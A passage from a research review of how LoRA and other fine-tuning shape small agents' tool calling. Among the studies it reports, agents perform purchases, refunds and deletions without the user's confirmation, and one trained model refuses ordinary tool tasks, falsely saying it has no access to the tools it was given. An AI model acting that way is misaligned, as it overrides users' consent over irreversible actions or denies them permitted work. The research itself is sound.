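None of these tests grades reasoning separately from the tool calls or the final answers. A study without tools comes closer to testing whether fine-tuning teaches reasoning or only its appearance. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate reasoning models' long solutions to mathematics and coding problems.

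The first comparison was between full SFT and LoRA, both using intact solutions. With 7,000 examples, rank-64 LoRA scored 86.6% on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, against 87.8% for full SFT. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 contest, LoRA scored 40.0% and full SFT 33.3%, a difference of two problems. Both scores were well above the model's 16.7% before training. LoRA can therefore produce a demanding way of reasoning, at least in a large model that probably had much of the ability already.

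In separate experiments they deliberately damaged the examples, starting from 4,618 correct mathematics solutions. The model averaged 56.7% on four benchmarks before training and 66.3% after training on the undamaged solutions. Some of the damage affected the content of the steps:

- Solutions with wrong final answers gave an average of 63.1%.
- Replacing half of all digits with random ones gave 64.2%.
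- Replacing every digit gave 2.7%.

Other changes left the text of each step intact but broke the connections between steps. Putting all the steps in random order reduced the average to 56.1%, about the level before training. Replacing them with steps from solutions to other problems reduced it to 44.5%.

In the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", structure means the logical sequence of a solution, in which one step follows from another and a correction refers to an actual earlier mistake. The models that learned only the look of a solution did badly. After training on solutions with two-thirds of the steps deleted, the model used words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but averaged only 53.5%. After training on shuffled steps, it began over 92% of its responses with such a word, before it had written anything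 to reconsider.

An opening "Wait" with nothing to reconsider resembles a needless tool call, since both have the right form but serve no purpose. In this experiment the examples caused the fault, because only they changed between runs. But Li, Cao and colleagues studied reasoning text without tools, and they do not say that they used LoRA for the runs with damaged examples. The LoRA comparison and the damage experiments are therefore separate evidence, and they do not establish how a LoRA-tuned model would respond to trajectories with the tool calls out of order.

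### Testing adapters, calls and reasoning together

Li, Yi and colleagues found that reasoning and tool calls pull a model's weights in different directions. They used RL to train text agents that answer questions with a search tool, and a single rank-16 adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning. They then nearly separated the two skills by using two rank-8 adapters, one active during search calls and the other during all remaining text, including the final answer. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the pair averaged 39.9% exactly correct answers across seven benchmarks, compared with 33.6% for full fine-tuning.

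In a test of reasoning alone, the agent with two adapters received the same search results that the fully fine-tuned agent had retrieved. It still answered more questions correctly, so its advantage did not come only from better searches. The two adapters had the same total rank as the single adapter, so their gain over the single adapter came from separating the two kinds of training rather than from greater capacity. The experiment did not measure whether either agent searched more than necessary.

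A larger LoRA adapter may improve an agent's answers without improving its choice of tools, which is another reason to measure reasoning and calling separately. *SCRIBE* (2025) tested LoRA ranks from 32 to 256 on two 8-billion-parameter models that use tools to answer students' questions. A GPT model judged the replies to 192 questions. One of the models, ToolACE-8B, scored highest for correctness at rank 256 but highest for the relevance of its tools at rank 32. The evidence is only suggestive, because the test relied on an automated judge and did not include full fine-tuning.

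No published study appears to examine adapter type, call rate and reasoning quality together. Such a study would need to train the same base model on the same trajectories with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at several ranks, using a well-chosen learning rate for each method. It would also need several runs per method, because the differences in call rate may be as small as those in the 6,000-example experiment.

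The study would also have to vary the training examples independently of the adapter. One set might contain a tool call in every trajectory, and another might include tasks that the model should answer directly. To cover RL, researchers would have to train a LoRA adapter and the full model with the same reward. Laskar and colleagues compared LoRA SFT with GRPO, so their comparison cannot isolate what LoRA does within RL.

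The call rate includes both needed and needless calls, so researchers would also have to find out which tasks need a tool by testing each model without tools. They would have to do this after training, because training may have changed what the model can do alone.

Testing reasoning would require measures that do not depend on how often the agent calls tools. One option is to measure accuracy on the same tasks without tools. Another is to give every agent identical tool results, as Li, Yi and colleagues did, and compare the answers.

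## Whether trained calling habits carry over to unfamiliar tools

In Laskar and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3 models, LoRA usually did best on questions from the same collection as its training examples but lost that lead on questions from other collections. Unfamiliar tests can distinguish agents that have learned what tools are for from agents that have learned surface cues, such as particular tool names or the usual wording of a request. Both kinds of agent can perform similarly on familiar tests, but those that have learned what tools are for should cope better when a tool has a new name, when all the tools are new, or when the tool they need is missing.

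New tools may also be harder to use, so the fairest comparison is with the same model before training. How much we can learn about transfer from a result depends on how unfamiliar the test was.

### From an office to a shop

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated environment called EffectWorld to study this. Its training half is an office assistant with 18 tools for contacts, email, a calendar and a task list. Each tool has a label for its effect. "Pure" tools only compute something, such as the date of next Friday, and "read" tools look something up. "Write" tools make changes the user can correct later, such as moving an event. "Destructive" tools do things nobody can undo, such as deleting an event or sending an email.

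With these labels, a program can judge a trajectory without help from a person or another model. It replays the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the office and checks whether they produce the right final state. It also checks that the agent got the user's confirmation before any destructive call, did not repeat an action when that would create a duplicate, and read each item before changing it. The agent's instructions state these three rules in words. In the main experiments, the agent gets each tool's name, description and parameters, but not its effect label.

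Kovalenko and Redchych used SFT to train rank-16 LoRA adapters for several small text models, chiefly Qwen3-4B. The 21,000 or so training examples included 5,976 office trajectories, and the rest came from public tool-use datasets. They then tested the models on three sets of tasks:

| Test | What was new | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, familiar tasks | Only the individual requests | 52.6% | 99.2% |
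| Office, harder tasks | Six distracting tools and eight kinds of task | 51.7% | 81.5% |
| Online shop | All 17 tools | 74.4% | 82.6% |

Almost all of the overall gain on the harder office tasks came from kinds of task that the model had practised, so it shows little transfer to new kinds, although the model did have to ignore the distracting tools. Most of the test consisted of the nine kinds of task from training, on which average success rose from 46.3% to 99.3%. On the eight new kinds, the average rose only from 57.3% to 59.7%.

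Success rates on the new kinds of task also moved in opposite directions. When a user asked the agent to cancel an event and said there was no need to ask first, success rose from 31.9% to 100%. When a user asked the agent to reply to someone who had never written to them, success fell from 74.5% to 19.1%. The simulated user contributed to some of these failures by approving every proposal, including a reply to the wrong person. Neither the trained nor the untrained model ever asked which of two contacts with the same first name the user meant.

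The shop is a better test of unfamiliar tools because its tools share no names or arguments with the office tools. After training, the model wrote about a third as much text per task, and its unnecessary calls fell from 0.86 to 0.63 per task. The efficient habits it learned with the office tools therefore carried over to some extent.

The habit of asking for confirmation did not carry over from the office tools to the shop tools. In the office, the untrained model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks, and training practically eliminated them. In the shop, the same training raised the number of unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. Success at buying an item fell from 75% to between 21% and 39%, depending on the adapter, mainly because the agents paid without asking.

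Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the agent had learned to tie confirmation to the names of the office tools. To test this, they added the effect labels to the tool descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, too small a change to rule out chance. Names may still explain part of the problem, since two sets of alternative names might have been too few, but the habit could also depend on other features of the office tasks.

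Unconfirmed calls also rose in three other small models, from 1 to 45 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 2 to 6 for Phi-4-mini and from 2 to 39 for Falcon3-3B. These comparisons are weaker because, before training, the three models solved only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks, and Phi-4-mini seldom called a tool, so it had few opportunities to skip a confirmation. Qwen3-4B already solved most shop tasks before training, so its rise in unconfirmed calls is more informative.

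### Refusals learned from public data

Another failure appeared only outside the familiar office tasks. With Kovalenko and Redchych's first adapter, Qwen3-4B solved 99.4% of those tasks. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a standard benchmark that compares a model's calls with reference calls. On the questions written by the benchmark's creators, the model's score fell from 88.0% before training to 31.4% afterward.

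With the adapter, the model mostly stopped calling tools. The untrained model called a tool for all 400 simple Python questions, while the trained model answered 374 of them without a call. In 255 of those answers, it wrote that it had no access to the tool provided in the prompt.

About 780 of the trajectories sampled from NVIDIA's public Nemotron-Agentic dataset, less than 4% of all the training examples, contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that...". The model had evidently learned to refuse requests that looked like computations. The office tests did not reveal this because each request clearly either needed an office tool or had nothing to do with one.

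Kovalenko and Redchych removed 1,751 public trajectories with refusal templates, limited how many examples opened without a call, and took out an arithmetic question that the office examples answered in prose. A new adapter trained on the cleaned data scored 84.8% on the same BFCL questions. They made the three changes together, so the result does not show how much of the recovery came from removing the refusals.

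The cleaning also removed useful examples of declining to call a tool. BFCL includes questions that none of the available tools fits, where the right response is to make no call. Qwen3-4B handled 88.8% of these correctly before training and 75.0% after training on the cleaned data, in which every public example contained a call. For instance, the model called an internal rate of return calculator when asked for an external rate of return, and a mortgage calculator when asked about compound interest. These calls were superficial because the tools matched the topic of the request but could not do what was asked.

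A model's BFCL score can also rise just because the format of its calls changes. On the questions that need a call, Phi-4-mini scored zero before training, because the official software could not read any of its calls, and 74.5% afterwards. When Kovalenko and Redchych accepted calls in other formats, such as Python code, the untrained model scored 24.7%. About a third of the apparent gain therefore came from writing calls in the expected format. The rest came from more substantial changes, as the trained model answered in prose less often and was better at making several calls when a question needed them.

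### The cue in the example

To restore the ability to decline, Kovalenko and Redchych tried two kinds of extra example. In the first, they removed the tool that an office task needed, so that the right answer was to say what was missing. In the second, they paired a public request with tools on the same topic that could not serve it, and used the untrained model's own refusal as the target. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B:

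| Training data | BFCL score when a call is needed | BFCL score when no tool fits | Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 88.8% | 7 |
| With stock refusals | 31.4% | 95.8% | 37 |
| Cleaned | 84.8% | 75.0% | 24 |
| Cleaned, with missing-tool examples | 87.0% | 75.0% | 42 |
| Cleaned, with unsuitable-tool examples | 86.7% | 89.6% | 64 |

Training on the missing-tool examples did not improve the score on BFCL questions where a tool was present but unsuitable. Training on the unsuitable-tool examples restored that score to its original level. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that a model learns to decline when it sees the cue that marked the training examples, and does not learn a general rule against calling tools that cannot help.

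The training transferred a little more broadly than that, since the missing-tool examples also raised the model's success from 19% to 58% on requests about people who had never written. But it could also transfer far too broadly. After the same kind of training, Falcon3-3B almost stopped calling the unfamiliar tools in shop tasks, going from 6.20 calls per task to 0.01, and its success fell from 35.4% to 17.4%.

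The unsuitable-tool examples also raised the number of unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop to 64 and reduced success at refunding delivered orders from 86% to 5%. Learning to tell suitable tools from unsuitable ones apparently made the model more likely to use a suitable tool without asking the user first.

Training directly against bad calls did not improve the model's judgment either. Kovalenko and Redchych collected calls that broke a rule or that replay had shown to be unnecessary, then trained the model to make them less likely. One such fault was handling items one at a time when a single call could handle them all. After training, success at adding several items to the shop's cart fell from 96% to 30%. Overall success in the shop was 20.8 points lower than that of a model given the same amount of further SFT. The penalties seem to have discouraged legitimate calls that resembled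 the bad ones.

### Familiar tools with different users

An agent can also lose good habits when the tools stay the same and only the users change. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) trained three small text models to book trains, taxis, hotels and restaurants. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights at reduced precision. The adapters had a rank of only 4, and the training data was 1,308 successful dialogues with cooperative simulated users.

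The trained agents completed over 90% of bookings for cooperative users, while most of the original models completed less than 4%. Shim and colleagues then simulated users who wandered off topic, lost patience, sent incomplete messages or asked for services the tools did not offer, such as a window seat when the train booking tool has no option for choosing seats. Requests for unavailable services test how an agent handles a missing tool when the other tools are familiar. The trained Qwen2.5-3B agent's success rate fell from 91.6% with cooperative users to 61.2% with users who made these requests.

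The agents also fetched tool documentation that they already had. For the Qwen2.5-3B agent, these repeated calls rose from 0.07 per dialogue with cooperative users to 1.86 with users who wanted unavailable services. They rose from 0.02 to 1.09 for the Qwen2.5-7B agent and from 0.05 to 1.46 for the Llama-3.2-3B agent. Each call was valid but could not make the missing service available.

Shim and colleagues say that fine-tuned agents repeat these calls more than untuned ones, but the untuned agents they tested used different and mostly much larger models. One of them, Llama-3.1-70B, made 1.91 repeated calls per dialogue in the same situation, more than any of the tuned agents. The experiment therefore does not establish that fine-tuning causes the repetition, though it does show that an agent that rarely repeats calls with cooperative users may do so often with others.

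More varied dialogues largely solved the problem. Shim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B again on the same number of dialogues, but 60% of them now involved uncooperative users. The agent's success rate rose from 61.2% to 85.7% with users who wanted unavailable services, and rose slightly with cooperative users. The adapter had the same rank in both runs, so its small size was not the reason the agent had failed to learn to handle these requests.

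### Familiar functions with different names

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* that a tool's name matters a good deal to small language models, although it should matter little to a model that understands the tool's description. These models often invent a plausible tool name that is not on the list they are given. Lee and colleagues attribute this to naming conventions the models learned in pretraining, and their method, PA-Tool, renames the tools to suit the model.

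PA-Tool gives the model a tool's description and asks it for a name 32 times. It then picks the name with the largest number of close variants among the other suggestions, on the theory that such clusters reflect familiar names. It renames parameters the same way and leaves all descriptions unchanged.

Renaming the tools still helped after fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with rank-32 LoRA on about 2,500 examples from MetaTool, a benchmark for choosing tools. On MetaTool questions that require more than one tool, the trained model scored 82.8% with the original names and 89.9% with the new ones. The training and test data were split by question, so many of the tools in the test had probably also appeared in training.

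Lee and colleagues did not use RoTBench in training, so its 568 other tools provide a stricter test. LoRA raised the model's score from 58.1% to 61.0%, and renaming the tools raised it to 65.7%. Renaming the tools without fine-tuning the model gave 68.6%, higher than any result with fine-tuning. Doubling the training data lowered the score from 61.0% to 59.1%, a difference of only two of RoTBench's 105 questions, which is weak evidence of growing specialisation.

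Renaming did not help when no suitable tool existed. It left the trained model's score unchanged at 57.1% and slightly lowered the score of the model with twice the training data. Where renaming did help, part of the reason may be that the new names were more informative, regardless of what the model had seen in pretraining. Human judges preferred the new names in about half of comparisons and the originals in only a tenth. One tool that turns text into decorative lettering was renamed from "Figlet" to "ascii_converter", which would also be clearer to a person. Still, the descriptions already contained this information, so the fine-tuned model relied on names more than it needed to.

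### Knowledge stored in the weights

Most agents read tool descriptions in their prompts. Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSense*, examined models that have to remember their tools instead. They gave each of about 47,000 tools its own new token and trained the models to produce that token, first from the tool's description and then from a user's request. This design lets researchers test whether a model that picks the right tool also knows what the tool does.

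A fully fine-tuned Gemma3-4B included a correct tool among its top 50 choices for 95.7% of requests written in the long, detailed style of its training data, but for 43.8% of shorter, vaguer requests closer to what people actually type. The tools were the same, so only the requests were unfamiliar. The short requests were not simply harder, since an ordinary OpenAI search model with no training on these tools did better on them (55.6%) than on the long ones (47.0%).

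Hathidara and colleagues also tested the Gemma model with multiple-choice questions about what its tools do. Its accuracy fell from 55.4% after the first stage of training to 31.4% after the second, when guessing would give 25%. On yes-or-no questions, its final accuracy was exactly 50%. By these measures, the model lost most of its ability to answer questions about its tools, even as it became much better at picking them.

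Some of the apparent loss may be in the model's ability to answer questions, since the second stage trained it only to produce tool tokens. Hathidara and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. Even so, one variant scored 34.4% on the yes-or-no questions, well below chance, which forgetting alone would not explain.

Changing the training requests fixed the transfer problem but not the loss of knowledge. When Hathidara and colleagues used short requests in the second stage, the model's success on new short requests rose from 43.8% to 87.8%. Its score on the multiple-choice questions fell further, to 26.0%, so a model can evidently choose tools accurately with almost no measurable knowledge of them.

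They also credit LoRA with preserving knowledge. In one matched pair of Gemma models, the LoRA version ended at 41.7% on the multiple-choice questions and the fully fine-tuned one at 29.8%. But the LoRA version already led 44.8% to 32.9% after the first stage of training, and both lost 3.1 points in the second. On the yes-or-no questions, the LoRA version lost more than the other model, falling from 79.8% to 56.4%. LoRA's advantage in this pair therefore came from the first stage, not from less forgetting in the second. The LoRA runs also trained the model's whole embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into numbers, so they were not a test of small adapters alone.

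The choice of base model made a larger difference. Qwen3.5-4B, about the same size as the Gemma model, still answered 61.7% to 72.8% of the multiple-choice questions after full fine-tuning with one token per tool. Among 14 model variants, those with more tool knowledge after the first stage generally handled short requests better after the second stage. This fits the idea that understanding tools helps with unfamiliar requests, although differences between the three base models could explain part of the pattern.

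Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result with a much smaller catalogue of 23 tools. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, they trained two text models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-4B, to plan industrial maintenance work with these tools. The roughly 1,700 training examples included facts about the tools, comparisons between easily confused ones, and complete plans. The models received no tool descriptions at test time, which cut the prompt from about 2,400 tokens to 128.

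Shemla and colleagues scored each plan by how well its set of tools matched a reference plan, where 1 is a perfect score. The best Gemma run scored 0.65. The untrained Gemma model scored 0.47 with the full tool descriptions and zero without them. QLoRA can therefore store enough about a small set of tools for a model to plan with them in situations it has not seen before.

The models were tested on new scenarios that used the same tools as in training. Shemla and colleagues state that they did not aim to cover unseen tools, and they split the 152 scenarios so that the 30 test scenarios had a similar mix of task types to the training scenarios. The trained models had also seen many plans in the required style, while the untrained model had only its prompt, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from knowing the tools and how much from knowing what a plan should look like.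 The score also did not depend on running the plans, so it does not measure how a model would respond to an unexpected result.

### Training on thousands of real tools

The evidence for wider transfer is stronger when training covers many tools and the test includes new ones. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) presents 17,540 tasks for 3,571 real online services from 40 countries. It splits the tasks by service, so many services in the 1,750 test tasks did not appear in training. Fine-tuning text models with LoRA improved results significantly, particularly for requests in languages other than English.

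Zhang and Zhu also report that their models choose tools better and make more precise calls on external benchmarks. These gains are harder to explain by memorised names, and they count against the view that LoRA teaches only a fixed set of calls. A model trained on thousands of differently named services should rely less on any one name than a model trained on 18 office tools.

The dataset's new services were only partly unfamiliar. Zhang and Zhu rewrote the documentation for every service in a uniform format, and the same group of language models wrote the requests and candidate answers for both training and test. The external benchmarks are more independent in these respects. The dataset's main scores compare the tools, parameters and values in a model's calls with those in a reference answer. Every task requires at least one call, so a model could score well by learning to read unfamiliar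 documentation without learning when not to call a tool.

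## Experiments that change the examples or the rewards

If training examples or rewards cause superficial calls, changing them should change how an agent uses its tools. Several research groups have tried this on image-reading agents and text agents, though few used LoRA.

### Many calls with little reasoning

In *PRIOR*, researchers at Berkeley and Meta asked whether agents keep the tool-calling habits they learn from SFT after RL. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, with one tool that enlarges part of an image and another that runs Python code. They do not report using LoRA.

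They built three SFT sets of 2,000 trajectories each, all including the same 500 trajectories without tools. The other 1,500 trajectories each had one tool call in the Low set, two or three in the Medium set, and at least four in the High set. Because the sets had about the same total length, more calls left less room for the reasoning before each one. Pre-call reasoning averaged 623 tokens in the Low set, 302 in the Medium set and 161 in the High set. For calls that ran code, it fell from 991 tokens in the Low set to 134 in the High set.

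All three models then went through identical RL, using GRPO with an outcome-only reward. The researchers tested them on 6,431 questions, with and without tools:

| SFT set | Stage | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy without tools | Questions with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | After SFT | 59.3% | 59.7% | 67.7% |
| Low | After RL | 67.7% | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| Medium | After SFT | 47.4% | 62.1% | 58.5% |
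| Medium | After RL | 67.7% | 70.6% | 20.8% |
| High | After SFT | 43.5% | 63.5% | 50.6% |
| High | After RL | 66.2% | 68.9% | 5.4% |

The agent trained on the most tool calls per example almost stopped calling tools. The Low agent called tools on three-quarters of the questions but was no more accurate with them than without them. Some of its calls may have raised accuracy while others lowered it by the same amount.

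*PRIOR* explains the diverging call rates with a simplified model of RL on a single question. In this model, the probability of each kind of attempt grows in proportion to its reward minus the average reward. Let I be the share of attempts that call a tool, C the success rate of those attempts and D the success rate of the rest. The average reward is then IC + (1 − I)D, and adding up the changes over all attempts with a call gives

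dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D).

Tool calling therefore becomes more common only if attempts with a call succeed more often than attempts without one. If half the attempts call a tool, and those attempts succeed 40% of the time against 60% for the others, the share of attempts with a call, I, falls at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 per unit of training time. This fits the High agent, which was 20 percentage points less accurate with tools than without them when RL began.

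In the same model, C rises at the rate C(1 − C), whatever happens to I, because successful attempts with a call replace unsuccessful ones. The calls that remain after RL can therefore look better even as the agent learns to avoid tools. The equation also reflects the problem of equal credit under an outcome-only reward, because it includes the success rate of attempts with a call but not whether the call caused the success.

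### Selecting examples by their pre-call reasoning

The three sets differed in number of calls and mix of tasks as well as in pre-call reasoning, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. To isolate it better, the researchers kept only the High trajectories with the most reasoning per call. The 320 remaining trajectories averaged 263 tokens before each call instead of 161. The researchers trained on this set four times to match the total amount of text in the original training.

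After RL, the filtered agent scored 69.8% with tools and the original High agent scored 66.2%. Without tools, the filtered agent had no advantage, scoring 68.6% against 68.9%. Tools raised the filtered agent's accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered the High agent's by 2.7, so the filtering evidently improved how the agent used them. The gap with tools was smaller when averaged over three training runs each, at 69.6% against 67.5%.

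Longer pre-call reasoning explains only part of the gain in the main run. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, call counts and trajectory lengths scored 68.4%, which accounts for more than half of that gain. Selecting the trajectories with the most total reasoning, which favours those with many calls, gave only 65.2%.

In a more direct test, the researchers started with a larger filtered set of 720 trajectories and deleted sentences from the middle of each pre-call reasoning passage until about half the text remained. They left the questions, calls, results and final answers unchanged. Accuracy after RL fell from 67.9% to 65.9%, which suggests that the deleted reasoning had helped the model learn. But they also trained on the shortened set for twice as many rounds, to match the amount of pre-call reasoning, so some of the drop could be due to the model seeing the same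 calls and answers twice as often.

The researchers then had a language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judge samples of trajectories with tool calls from MathVista and WeMath, two benchmarks of mathematical questions about images. The table gives the share of decisions that the judge approved after RL:

| Decision | MathVista, High | MathVista, filtered | WeMath, High | WeMath, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
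| Making the first call | 62.5% | 46.9% | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| Choosing a suitable tool and arguments | 21.5% | 35.5% | 57.1% | 65.6% |
| Using the result of successful code | 41.9% | 71.3% | 58.5% | 84.2% |

The filtered data improved how the agent made calls and used their results on both benchmarks, but it is unclear whether it improved the decision to call. Even after filtering, the judge, GPT-6.1-Sol, found fault with almost two-thirds of the calls on MathVista. It judged the calls without access to the correct answer or the agent's identity, which reduces the risk of bias. However, the two agents' samples could contain different questions, and they may have been small. Most of the percentages for the first call match a sample of 32 trajectories. If that was the sample size, the fall on MathVista amounts to five trajectories.

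Although the filtered agent's calls were better, they became less frequent at first. In a longer RL run, it called tools on 58.5% of questions at the start, 5.2% after 32 updates and 19.1% after 64, by which point the High agent's rate had fallen to 0.1%. The filtered agent's accuracy after 64 updates was 69.4%, no better than after 32 updates in the main run, so the additional calls do not seem to have produced more correct answers.

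### When reasoning and calling share the same weights

Poor tool use might also arise because RL trains two different skills in one set of weights. Li and colleagues, who found that reasoning tokens and tool-call tokens produce nearly perpendicular weight updates, tried to measure what joint training costs an agent. Their method, Capability Effect Attribution, compares six versions of a text agent that answers questions with a search tool:

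- the base model, before RL
- a model that RL trained only on its reasoning tokens
- a model that RL trained only on its search-call tokens
- a model that RL trained on both
- a hybrid in which the base model writes the reasoning and the search-trained model writes the searches
- a hybrid in which the reasoning-trained model writes the reasoning and the base model writes the searches

Each version answers every question 50 times. The method converts its success rate s into log-odds, z = log(s / (1 − s)), and treats z as a sum of separate effects: one for each skill and one for each pair of skills trained together. Six versions give six equations, enough to solve for all six effects. The hybrids cancel out of the interaction between reasoning and tool use, which is

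z(both) − z(reasoning only) − z(search only) + z(base).

Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the search-trained model 40% and the reasoning-trained model 50%. If their gains in log-odds added up, the jointly trained model would succeed 73% of the time. If it succeeds 60% of the time instead, the interaction is about −0.58. The jointly trained model is still the best of the four, so an agent may have improved even when the interaction is negative. A negative interaction means that joint training gained less than expected.

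The interaction was negative for most questions, in models from two families with 3 to 8 billion weights. Li and colleagues conclude that the two skills compete. But most of the negative values came from questions with high accuracy, so they may instead result from the formula. If all three trained models answer a question correctly every time, the formula gives a negative interaction unless the base model does too, even though joint training did no harm. Li and colleagues excluded questions that all six versions always failed, but they don't mention excluding questions that the trained versions always got right.

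The perpendicular updates are not strong evidence of conflict either. If both updates are equally large, a step in their average direction improves both skills, with about 71% as much progress on each as a step of the same length devoted to that skill alone. Updates in opposite directions would be a more serious problem.

The better evidence for interference comes from separating the skills. Li and colleagues' method, DART (Disentangled Action-Reasoning Tuning), gives an agent one adapter for reasoning and another for tool use. A special token that opens a search request switches on the tool adapter, so each token trains only one adapter. This agent outscored one with a single adapter of the same total rank.

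DART raised average question-answering accuracy by 1.7 to 10.2 points over ordinary joint training, with the smallest gain in a 14-billion-weight model and the largest in a 3-billion-weight one. It improved a model that writes database queries only slightly, from 71.6% to 73.1%. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MixLoRA, an existing method that blends several adapters at each token, scored 36.2%, compared with 33.6% for joint training and 39.9% for DART. This suggests that partial separation gives only part of the benefit.

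DART's searches also returned a passage containing the answer more often, so its calls became more useful. But DART still used an outcome-only reward, so it could improve an agent's searches without teaching the agent to skip needless ones.

### When training to reason makes calls worse

*PRIOR* suggests that more reasoning before a tool call improves the call. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) found that strengthening a model's reasoning can also make it call tools that don't exist or don't fit the task.

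Each request needed one of 296 tools, and that tool was withheld from the agent. In one test, the user asked for the tool by name but the agent had no tools. In the other, the agent had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both cases was to say that the request was impossible. A language model judged whether the agent had instead invented a tool or misused the one it had.

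Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text model, with GRPO on a set of tool tasks called SynTool. One version had to reason before acting, and the other called tools without writing any reasoning first:

| Version | Bad calls with no tool | Bad calls with an irrelevant tool | Reward on SynTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
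| RL with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Both runs used the same training data, reward and settings, so Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step. But the version that reasoned also learned far more from RL, as measured by its reward. Reasoning may have caused some of its bad calls indirectly, by helping it learn the tool tasks more thoroughly. The prompt for the irrelevant-tool test may also have contributed, since it instructed the reasoning model to think and then call functions.

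Bad calls also became more common after RL on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no tools, which is harder to explain as a habit learned from tool tasks. Turning on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, which requires no retraining, mostly had a smaller effect. In Qwen3-8B, it raised bad calls from 36.2% to 56.8% when an irrelevant tool was present. With no tools, they rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, an increase of about four requests out of 296.

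These findings are compatible with *PRIOR*, because the two studies tested different abilities. The *PRIOR* agents always had the same two tools, and the filtered examples showed them how to turn a question into a sensible call. Yin and colleagues tested what an agent does when no sensible call exists. If calling a tool is nearly always rewarded in training, the equation in *PRIOR* predicts that RL will keep making calls more common, and the agent will get no practice at declining. That could explain the SynTool result, but not the mathematics result.

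Yin and colleagues also tried to reduce the agent's bad tool calls. Telling it not to use tools it hadn't explicitly been given lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5% when it had no tools. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, worked better. In some pairs, the preferred response said that a tool was missing instead of inventing one. In others, it called an available tool instead of refusing. Bad calls fell to 55.8% with no tool and 71.4% with an irrelevant one, but the reward on SynTool dropped from 0.45 to 0.34.

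Two methods tested on one agent are too few to support their general conclusion that reducing bad calls unavoidably makes an agent less capable. Kovalenko and Redchych's examples with unsuitable tools restored Qwen3-4B's ability to decline and slightly raised its score on questions that needed a call, although they worsened its behaviour in the online shop.

### Examples that explain when to call

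*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to fix the problem in text agents tuned with LoRA. It calls the problem tool overuse and defines the overuse rate as the share of all questions for which a model uses a tool even though it can answer without one. Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B had an overuse rate above 50% on GSM8K.

Qian and colleagues' training set contains over 3,000 questions that mix easy and hard parts. A question might combine simple arithmetic with a difficult calculation, or a stable fact with one that changes often. GPT-4o divided each question into steps, marked the steps that needed a tool, and wrote a reason for each choice. The tools could run code, search the web or ask the user a question. The researchers then used SFT with rank-16 LoRA to train five models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

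They report 24% fewer calls on average, but this figure combines large reductions on two kinds of question with an increase on the third. The table gives simple averages over the five models:

| Questions | Calls before training | Calls after training | Score without tools, before training | Score with tools, before training | Score with tools, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.65 | 0.81 | 51.9% | 50.8% | 53.9% |
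| Changing facts | 1.74 | 1.01 | 31.6% | 57.8% | 66.6% |
| Vague requests | 2.92 | 3.63 | Not measured | 66.5% | 82.7% |

In mathematics, training mainly reduced the number of tool calls. The trained agents scored only two points higher than the untrained models did without tools, and one of them, Mistral-Small, scored lower (69.8% against 72.3%). The result was similar on GSM8K, which was not in the training data. Training cut Llama-3.1-8B's calls from 2.53 to 0.76 per question, but its accuracy of 83.4% was barely above the 82.3% that the untrained model reached without tools.

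The agents got better answers from fewer searches on questions about changing facts, so their searches became more useful. But every question in this group contained a fact that needed looking up, so the result does not show that the agents had learned when to search. An agent that always searched exactly once would have had almost the same call rate.

The vague requests each lacked two to four details that only the user could supply. The score is the share of the user's stated preferences that the final response covered. Four of the five models asked more questions after training, and all five covered more of the preferences. The extra calls were evidently useful, and a method that simply discouraged calls would have prevented them.

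The improvement may come from the mix of questions or from practice with the tools rather than from the written reasons. Qian and colleagues compared their trained agents with untrained models that had tools and with models trained to reason without tools, but they did not train a model on the same trajectories with the reasons removed. GPT-4o's labels also did not depend on what each of the five models could do alone, although a 70-billion-parameter model presumably needs a calculator less often than a 7-billion-parameter one.

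### Giving credit to individual calls

In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed how each tool call affects the reward. They trained image-reading agents, mainly based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that run code to crop or otherwise process images. They do not report using LoRA. For the SFT stage, they removed examples that the base model could solve without tools and examples whose code failed to run.

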